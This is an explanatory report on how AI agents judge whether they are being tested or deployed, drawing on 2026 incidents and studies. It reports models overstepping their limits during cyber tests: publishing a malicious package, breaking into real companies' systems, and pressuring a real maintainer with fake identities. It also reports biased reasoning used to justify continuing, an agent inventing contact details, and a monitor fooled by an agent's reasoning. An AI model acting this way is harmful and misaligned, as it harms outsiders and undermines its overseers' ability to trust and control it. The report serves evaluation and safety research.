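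The run cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had made a decision. People stepped in four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent couldn't find login details it had already received.

The test used real services and had real effects. An app joined Apple's review queue, and the public can now download it. To fill in a form's phone number field, the agent made up a number from a range reserved for fiction, so a real company received false contact details. Genuine certificates would have correctly shown the agent that it was dealing with Apple, but they couldn't have shown that the project was a test.

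The agent knew it was being tested because Kapoor and colleagues told it. They thought that hiding a test from capable models was becoming impractical, and that future agents might read about the project online. They also argue that evaluation awareness matters less in a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. This argument holds only for successes, since an agent that knows it is being tested could fail on purpose. Kapoor and colleagues had also told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the phone number.

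A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had much more serious effects on outsiders. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, on two simulated networks. It left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber requests. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

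In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

These sessions combined a simulated target with the real internet, so an agent could be right about one and wrong about the other. According to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* (2026), the agent at first suspected that the whole internet was a simulation, then judged GitHub to be real because the services it reached behaved like real ones. It still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports. If so, it was right that GitHub was genuine and that it was in a test, but wrong that the people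 on GitHub were part of the test too. AISI was more cautious in August, saying its analysis gave a mixed picture and it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

An evaluator can also accidentally expose outsiders to a test, as happened in the incidents Anthropic disclosed that July. An agent using a genuine service could therefore be in a careful test, in a careless one, or doing ordinary work.

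### How far a genuine chain should move an estimate

A calculation with made-up figures shows how little a genuine certificate chain can add to the evidence that an agent is in deployment. Of 1,000 sessions, 500 are deployment, 300 are tests that use the live service through a proxy, and 200 are tests that use a mock or a recording.

Assume that the agent sees an unintercepted certificate chain in 70% of the deployment sessions, 70% of the live-service tests, and none of the tests that use mocks or recordings. The other deployment sessions lack one because companies and sandbox providers often intercept traffic for ordinary reasons.

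| | Sessions | With an unintercepted chain | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Test with the live service | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Test with a mock or recording | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 440 |

Of the 560 sessions with an unintercepted chain, 350 are deployment, so finding such a chain raises the agent's probability of being in deployment from 50% to 62.5%. That leaves a 37.5% chance that it is in a test. The increase comes entirely from excluding mocks and recordings. An unintercepted chain is equally common in deployment and in live-service tests, so there are five deployment sessions for every three of those tests both before and after the check.

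More checks of the same kind don't help. A matching pin or a signed answer with a nonce can confirm that the service is live, but the agent already knew that, and a test that uses the live service passes these checks as often as deployment does. With these starting figures, learning more about the payment company can't raise the probability of deployment above 62.5%.

In the 440 sessions without an unintercepted certificate chain, the probability of deployment falls to 34%, but the service is live in 240 (55%). An agent that took a private issuer as permission to try out refunds would send them to the real payment company more often than not. Some of those refunds might run in test mode, but the certificate wouldn't show which.

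The result depends most on how often evaluators intercept traffic when they test with live services. They may intercept traffic more often than other companies do, because they want to log requests or block particular ones. Only this assumption changes in the next table.

| Live-service tests with an unintercepted chain | Deployment, if the agent sees one | Deployment, if it doesn't | Service is live, if it doesn't |
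|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 77% | 28% | 63% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 34% | 55% |
| 100% | 54% | 43% | 43% |

If evaluators intercept much more often than everyone else, a genuine certificate chain is fairly good evidence of deployment. But nobody seems to have published the figures an agent would need to check this. An evaluator who knows that agents reason this way can also switch to a forwarding proxy, which puts the agent in the bottom row.

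The assumption about mocks is also slightly too generous, because a domain's owner can run a mock on it with a valid certificate. If a tenth of the mocks and recordings in the first table had an unintercepted chain, seeing such a chain would raise the probability of deployment to 60% instead of 62.5%.

To distinguish deployment from a test with the live service, the agent needs evidence about something other than the service, most obviously the task. Suppose someone asks the agent to hide a refund from the company's auditors, and such requests are three times as common in live-service tests as in deployment. An agent that has seen a genuine chain should lower its estimate of the probability of deployment from 62.5% to about 36%.

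### Suspicion from the task and from the environment

Two studies from 2026 tried to separate these sources of suspicion. Both built on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and making up the output of every tool.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, made Petri's simulation resemble Claude Code more closely by copying its tools and the way it manages a conversation. They then collected records of AISI staff using the real Claude Code, had a model summarise each one as a task, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They showed models one real and one simulated record and asked which came from an evaluation. Because both sets of records covered the same kinds of task, a model could succeed only by noticing something wrong with the environment.

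The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, got only 62% correct, and most did worse than chance. (GPT-5 was tested in other experiments in the study but not this one.) The models did much better when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. Their explanations often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject rather than faults in the simulation.

In the sabotage tasks, the pre-release Opus 4.5 also mentioned, unprompted, the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively.

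Souly and colleagues argue that when a task makes a model suspicious, its behaviour in the test is still representative if the same tasks come up in deployment, because the model will be just as suspicious there. This is convincing for ordinary coding but less so for sabotaging safety research, because a model may rarely or never meet such a situation in deployment, and the evaluator then can't check how suspicious it would be.

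Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They took the user's first message from 50 real Claude Code sessions and had Petri simulate the rest. The model under test then judged whether the simulation or the original was more realistic. It judged each pair in both orders, for 100 judgments per model. A perfect simulation would be chosen half the time.

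One way to improve the simulation is to have the simulating model draft each action, get criticism from a copy of the model under test, and revise the draft. Another is to run the model under test inside the real Claude Code program while the simulation still supplies the tool results. Revision raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points. Running the real program raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of the four models but didn't help on the fourth. On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the better of the two methods still won less than 20% of the time.

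If a model identifies the evaluation 62% of the time, the simulation's win rate is 38%, so the later result looks considerably worse for evaluators. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but the tasks, the prompts and the real sessions also differed, and Ahlqvist and colleagues note that they haven't validated the models' judgments of realism.

In high-stakes coding tasks, such as one in which the model could copy itself to another machine, using the real Claude Code program raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. More authentic software seems to make little difference for a strong model when the task itself looks like a test.

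Neither study connected the model to live outside services. If a model had checked the payment company's certificate in one of these simulations, another language model would have made up the result. Using the real company would remove this source of suspicion, but nobody seems to have measured how much less suspicious the model would be overall. A request to sabotage safety research would still look just as unusual.

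### Choosing between a mock, a recording and a live proxy

For evaluators, a genuine service is therefore a limited gain in realism, and it can cost a lot in repeatability and safety.

| | Mock | Recording | Live proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Invented content, and usually no valid public certificate | Real content, but no fresh handshake with the service and no answer to unforeseen requests | Real content, and a genuine chain if the proxy only forwards |
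| Repeatability | High, because the evaluator can reset it | High, as long as the agent makes the recorded requests | Low, because the service changes and the agent's actions may be permanent |
| Harm to third parties | None, if the agent can't reach anything else | None from replaying, though the recording may contain private data | Possible, unless something limits what the agent can do |

A mock is usually the best choice for measuring whether an agent can use a payment service correctly, because the evaluator needs many identical runs and an agent that suspects a mock still has to send the right request to succeed. Suspicion matters much more in a test of honesty or restraint, where a recording may be a good compromise. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE, a method that replays real sessions and adds a test prompt at the end. Another method has a new model write the next response in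 anonymised production conversations, and the model shows evaluation awareness at close to the rate seen in real traffic. The history in these tests is genuine, so the evaluator doesn't need a live service to make it convincing. But if the model then makes a new tool call, the evaluator still has to supply the result.

Live services make sense when a test is about the outside world, such as whether Apple will publish an agent's app. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are hard to repeat and can't reliably rank models, because there are few runs and the internet keeps changing. To limit the burden on Apple, they stopped their two rehearsals before submission. They also told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them. They mention that agents in another project, AI Village, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

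AISI has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time. It is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. These controls can make a run less realistic, because a proxy that blocks only some kinds of request to a site has to intercept the traffic, and the agent then no longer sees the site's genuine certificate chain.

For the refund agent, a sensible compromise would be a Stripe sandbox behind a forwarding proxy that blocks all other sites. The agent gets a genuine certificate chain but can't move money or contact strangers. However, the "sk_test_" key reveals the sandbox. If the evaluator hides the key by having a proxy insert it, the agent no longer sees the genuine chain. If the harness runs the refund tool, the agent sees neither the key nor the certificate. This is also common in ordinary work, so it should arouse little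 suspicion.

An evaluator shouldn't put an agent on the open internet just to make the certificates look right. On the figures above, a genuine certificate chain raises the agent's estimate that it is deployed by 12.5 points, while the people at the other end of its connections bear all the risk.

### A signed statement from the developer

The payment company can't tell the agent whether it is in a test, because the company doesn't know, and no certificate can settle the question. The people running the session do know, so a statement from them could settle it if the agent had good reason to believe it.

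Finnveden's promise never to lie when a particular string is present and Forethought's honesty policy are both meant to provide such a reason. A signed statement of this kind for the refund session might contain the agent's nonce, a hash of its instructions, a list of the real sites, a sentence on whether refunds move money, and an expiry date. The nonce and the hash would tie the statement to this session. The developer would publish its public key and enter every statement in a public log, much as certificate authorities do with certificates.

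The developer doesn't always know whether a session is a test either. Its customers run their own tests before launching a product, and outside evaluators such as AISI design theirs independently. The developer can truthfully sign "we aren't testing you in this session", but it can sign "nobody is testing you" only if it can rely on what its customers tell it. The company that deploys the agent might be a better signer, though the model is less likely to have learned about that company in training.

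A statement about deployment also changes what an agent should infer in sessions without one. If the developer attached a truthful "this is deployment" to every deployment session, the agent could recognise every test by the missing statement. Attaching it to only a few deployment sessions avoids most of the problem. With the same 500 deployment sessions and 500 tests, a statement in 10% of the deployment sessions leaves 450 without one, so an agent that doesn't see a statement should lower its estimate of deployment only from 50% to 47%.

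A statement about scope avoids the problem. "The people on GitHub are real and are not part of your task" can be true in both testing and deployment, so an evaluator can include it in both without revealing which one the agent is in. It would have addressed the mistake that the agent in AISI's test seems to have made. AISI notes that it gave the agents no specific instruction against using the open internet in this way or against manipulating people, because such instructions hadn't previously seemed necessary. An unsigned statement might have been enough, since a signature becomes useful when the agent has reason to doubt who wrote the statement.

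An AI developer could still sign a false statement that a session is real deployment, since it benefits from tests that its models believe are real. Lying is riskier if the statement is in a public log, because an employee or auditor who knows that the session was a test could compare it with the log and prove that the developer signed a falsehood. If the statement exists only inside a sealed sandbox, the developer can avoid this risk by deleting it afterwards.

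The log helps only if someone outside the company can find out what kind of session it was. Forethought's policy is meant to provide this check, but a company could fake the records, so the agent still has to estimate how often the developer lies. Suppose the developer attaches "this is deployment" to 10% of deployment sessions and, falsely, to 1% of tests. In 1,000 sessions split evenly between the two, there would be 50 true statements and 5 false ones, so an agent that saw one could be 91% confident that it was in deployment. A perfect certificate gave only 62.5%, so a fairly honest developer's statement would be much better evidence of deployment. If the developer attached the statement to 10% of tests as well, it wouldn't be evidence either way.

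An honest signer can also be wrong. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody meant to deceive the agent, and a signature on that prompt would have been valid. Whoever signs a statement about a session therefore has to check the configuration first, including which sites the agent can actually reach.

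Finnveden's doubts about signature schemes apply here too, since the agent has to verify the signature and look up the log with tools that the evaluator may control. A model can recognize his reserved string without any calculation, but it can't inspect the filter that keeps the string out of other people's messages.

An agent does little harm by believing an unverified claim that refunds are real. But if it believes a claim that nothing is real, it may send a stranger's money to the thief who wrote the message. An agent that can't verify such a claim should ignore it and treat the refund as real.

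## How AI agents read this evidence in 2026

Developers can be honestly mistaken when they tell an agent that its environment is simulated. In several cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic believed this, but the test machines were online.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the first three incidents Anthropic found. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises had left a route to the internet open, and three models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

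The models had many signs that they were online but interpreted them differently. Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the internet was simulated. An unreleased research model ran tests and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on.

### Unfamiliar issuers and an unexpected year

Mythos 5 thought it could solve its exercise by publishing a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then decided that this PyPI was simulated. According to Anthropic, it decided this because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, which were genuine, and because the systems showed the year 2026. The package was online for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and Mythos 5 used login details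 from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Neither a date later than the training data nor an unfamiliar issuer is good evidence of a simulation. An agent should expect both if a year has passed since its training ended, but Mythos 5 treated them as two separate signs of staging. It would have learned more by following the certificate chain to its root, which it was more likely to recognise.

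Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, gives an example of the same mistake from later stress tests. A model argued that the certificates would have 2025 dates on the real internet, "in reality (2025)". It correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, but its argument was circular because it assumed that the present was 2025 and then rejected the certificates for having later dates. A model that reasons this way can't learn the date from any certificate, because it will dismiss every correct one as fake.

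Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and questioned the model. At action 81 (an action is one tool call), Anthropic asked how likely the target was to be real. The model answered 5%, citing a fake certificate chain and a simulated clock, and attributed part of the 5% to the possibility that a proxy was intercepting TLS. This allowance was too small, because interception is common in ordinary work. When asked why it was going ahead despite a 5% chance that the target was real, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, although it had seen no new evidence.

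Even a 5% chance that the registry was real should have been enough to stop the agent. If an agent's estimates are right and it publishes harmful software to solve an exercise whenever it sees a 5% chance that the registry is real, it will attack strangers once in every twenty tries.

### The same outputs with and without their context

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence out of context. Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each tool output from the run by itself, and they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, Anthropic found, the model clearly took an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question in the other 27%. Anthropic calls the 1% a share of all actions, but the run had almost 1,900 actions, so the figure probably refers to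 a subset of about 300.

One of the three cases came at action 81, when the bot protection on PyPI's registration page made the model suspect that it was on the real internet. By the next action, it was again fairly confident that it wasn't.

The comparison probably overstates the bias. The separate instances saw each output without the earlier context, in which Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access. Anyone who trusts that statement should judge more of the outputs simulated. The instances also had to give an answer, while the model in the run could ignore the question. But that explains only the 27% of outputs the model didn't comment on, and it called fewer than 2% of the others real.

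The model should also have trusted the prompt less as it reached more real websites. Instead, its answers to Anthropic's questions acknowledged a possible effect on the real world less often. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, around action 70, up to 88% of answers did so. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

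Some changes in the rate were unrelated to the internet. The harness twice compacted the context, shortening the run's long history. The rate fell to almost zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second. The model's conclusion after a compaction may depend on whether the shortened history keeps its earlier conclusion or the evidence. The rate also rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described its question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

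### Evidence that changed the model's words

Anthropic then tested whether stronger evidence would have stopped the attack. It went back to action 67 in the transcript, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, edited what the model had just seen, and re-ran it from there, a method called resampling. The edits added either signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or signs of a fake one.

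When the model saw signs of a real system, the share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour didn't change significantly. It took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of the re-runs, whichever signs it had seen. At action 58, before it had done anything harmful, the rate was higher, between 74% and 89%, but the added evidence again made no significant difference.

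The 88% is the share of re-runs in which the model mentioned that the target might be real, not the probability it gave to that. When Anthropic asked afterwards whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, the evidence of a real system only raised how often the model acknowledged this from 10% to 17%, and the error bars overlap. The added certificates may have led the model to hedge without much changing its estimate. A reviewer who reads "this may be real" in a log shouldn't assume that the agent became more careful.

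A plain statement worked much better. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated service, none of the re-runs uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do it. The statement probably worked because the model didn't have to infer anything from it. Such a line is still very weak evidence, because anyone who controls the output can write it. The certificate details were inserted text too, but an agent could have checked them with its own handshake.

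The effect of a clear instruction can wear off quickly. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns.

Even explicit evidence had little effect in AISI's July test, which deliberately allowed internet access and is the subject of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped in 5% of re-runs when given evidence that the targets were real developers, compared with 2% without it, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). AISI found that the model often acknowledged the risk and continued, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project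 in test*.

### A fingerprint, a fast reply and a missing folder

The research model investigated its surroundings much more carefully than Mythos 5. Partway through the model's exercise, the target machine shut down on schedule, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. It spent about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) testing whether this internet was real. Three of its observations show how easily an agent can give weak evidence too much weight.

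The first piece of evidence was a certificate authority in the machine's trust store whose fingerprint matched the published one. This shows little by itself, because anyone can install a genuine root. But internet services were also presenting genuine certificates. To build a replica, somebody would have needed a valid certificate and its private key for every well-known site the model contacted, or would have had to tamper with the client. An intercepting proxy wouldn't explain the evidence either, because its certificates would have chained to a different root.

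The second observation was a reply that seemed too fast. A test request that had worked earlier now returned "not found" after 0.155 seconds, and the model thought that a real answer through its SOCKS proxy, a relay for network connections, would have taken much longer. By the timing formula, one round trip in that time allows a route of up to 15,500 kilometres by fibre, and a request on a connection that is already open needs only one. A new encrypted connection through a SOCKS proxy usually needs five round trips between the agent and the proxy, and three between the proxy and the server. If the proxy is *a* kilometres from the agent and the server is *b* kilometres from the proxy, the limit becomes

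5*a* + 3*b* ≤ 15,500 km

With a proxy 500 kilometres away, the server could be another 4,300 kilometres away. The reply would have been impossibly fast for any server only if the connection was new and the proxy was more than 3,100 kilometres from the agent, but test machines and their proxies are often in the same data centre. The change from success to "not found" shows only that something changed, and files disappear from real servers too.

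The third observation was that a well-known public storage folder was missing. This is some evidence that the service is a replica, because an incomplete copy might lack the folder, but the folder's owner could also have deleted it or made it private.

A calculation with made-up figures shows how these observations combine. It assumes that the observations are independent and that genuine chains appear in 99% of cases on the real internet and 1% of replicas. A reply this fast occurs in 60% of real cases and 80% of replicas, and the folder is missing in 10% of real cases and 30% of replicas. The table gives the probability of a replica after each observation, for two starting estimates.

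| Starting estimate | After genuine chains | After the fast reply | After the missing folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 11% | 27% |
| 99% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

An agent that starts out 99% sure it is facing a replica can therefore still reasonably believe so at the end. Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access doesn't justify such a high starting estimate. Once the model could reach well-known websites, either the statement was wrong or somebody had built a copy of the internet. Evaluators often misconfigure networks, but nobody is known to have copied the entire internet for a test, so the starting estimate should have been far below 90%.

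The model also considered whether it was running in a sealed replica set to a future date, because its machine showed June 2026. It could have tested this with a recent Bitcoin block header, which would have taken a huge amount of computation to forge in advance. A header wouldn't rule out a replica built in June 2026, but the genuine certificates were already strong evidence against that.

In its written reasoning, the model treated 31% of the observations from this period as signs of the real internet, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. When a separate instance was shown the same observations one at a time, it treated 66% as signs of the real internet. When Anthropic re-ran this period of testing, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion wasn't a chance result.

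The goal of finishing its task seems to have influenced how the model read the evidence. When Anthropic replaced the mixed evidence with unambiguous signs of the real internet, the model never attacked the targets, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. An agent that is allowed to give up has less reason to decide that the evidence permits it to continue. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the model a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, then re-ran it from the point where it found that its target had shut down. The model used the command within four turns every time.

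### A real company and no permission

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company's chat application when it found a real company with almost the same name. It recognized without help that the target was real, and in its reasoning it mentioned a real website with real users. It broke into that company's systems in four runs.

When Anthropic questioned the model during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. Asked what the system was, it gave average probabilities of 47% to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to an unrelated company.

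Anthropic re-ran the model with different additions to the transcript and recorded how often it acted against the company.

| Addition | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access isn't permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
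| A note from the operator that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference. The percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs per row, and if that is the number, the gap between 69% and 67% is a single run. Anthropic expected this result because the record showed only that the company was real, which the model already treated as true. Both additions about permission had a large effect.

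A certificate would have helped Opus 4.7 no more than the registration record did, because a certificate can show that a server belongs to a certain company but not that the company has agreed to an attack. The model correctly believed that the service was genuine and that it was in a test, but it still harmed people who had nothing to do with the test. Whenever Anthropic asked who had given it permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, the model conceded that its actions weren't permitted.

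Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system. This model never described its surroundings as simulated. It believed the machines it found were part of the exercise, partly because they had all started at the same time, as freshly installed practice machines would. But companies also start many machines at once. A monitor that only searches for the word "simulation" in an agent's reasoning would have missed this mistake.

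### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic said the models had acted on a false belief, which they had "arguably reasonably" formed because they had been misinformed. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company.

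By September, Anthropic had changed its view, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now saw two failings: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could cause harm). The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

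The new explanation fits the experiments better, since a simple mistake about the facts doesn't explain why the same outputs looked real on their own but simulated in context. But the new explanation doesn't rule out a false belief, because biased reasoning can produce one. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

Anthropic looked for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. Of 234 actions where the model referred to the environment as simulated, 44 had descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. These descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive by itself.

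Anthropic's other methods have limits too. A model's written reasoning may leave out part of what influences it, and its answers to questions change with the wording. The research model conceded at least partly every time that its reasoning had been biased, but this is weak evidence because the question included the accusation that it had dismissed evidence that the internet was real. Resampling starts in the middle of a run, so the model may continue what it sees itself already doing. In longer re-runs, another Claude model made up the tool outputs. Language models also did most of the grading, which is one reason Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than single percentages.

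*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), a study of office tasks, provides some independent support for the idea of biased reasoning. The researchers gave agents a private reason for preferring one assignment, then had a colleague's agent ask them to justify their preference. In 20 cases, an agent built on an open-weight model recognised in its reasoning that a claim was false before making it, and in 18 of these it argued the doubt away. Mythos 5 similarly noticed signs that PyPI was real and dismissed them. The pattern is less likely to be peculiar to Claude because it also appears in other companies' models.

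Training may have made the bias worse. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, and it suggests that the models may therefore lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. That assumption is usually correct in training, but a model that starts with it in a session with live internet access will need much more evidence than it should to conclude that the services are genuine.

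To test newer models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 took the infrastructure to be real but the people to be bots or actors. The newer models acted harmfully only when they said the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show how they would behave on the real internet.

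The agent's reading of the evidence can also mislead reviewers. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Reviewers should therefore look at the raw tool outputs, including certificates, before reading the agent's account of them.

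Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's analysis because the company has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run. It has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an investigation that was to run for at least eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published the results by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a lighter review of a different document, based only on Anthropic's August report.

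### A certificate that identified the evaluator

For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their own research platform. They asked it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it.

The agent identified AISI by name from domain names in the network settings and TLS certificates that referred to the institute. It also inferred an employee's full name from a username, recognised the cloud provider, and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand models. AISI tried to remove such clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information.

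The certificates were informative because of the names in them. An agent that sees a certificate for an organisation that tests AI models should raise its estimate that it is being tested, because such certificates, unlike a payment company's, are much more common in tests than in deployment. But records collected by Souly and colleagues show that AISI's staff also use coding agents for ordinary work, so the certificate isn't proof of a test.

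AISI warns that removing every clue may not help, because an empty environment can also suggest a test. Evaluators who want realism should probably replace identifying names with ordinary ones instead of deleting them. AISI had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can find but not how often one would look while doing some other task.

### Agents that noticed a simulated clock

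A clock's behavior can be a more reliable sign of a simulation than the year. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after a simulated habitat and its crew. In early experiments, some of them inferred that they were in a simulation from a clock that didn't move between tool calls, sensor timestamps that counted up from zero, and some names that looked like placeholders.

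The frozen clock is good evidence, because a working machine's clock advances whatever the date is. Unlike Mythos 5's argument from the year 2026, this argument doesn't depend on when the model's training data ended. The timestamps are weaker evidence, because many real devices count time from when they were switched on.

The researchers corrected the environment, for example by making each tool call advance the clock slightly. Afterwards, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in only three reports across 672 episodes, and the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of them. But the researchers judged the corrections only by these reports, and they acknowledge that the reports can't guarantee that an agent takes the habitat to be real. An agent may notice an odd clock and not mention it.
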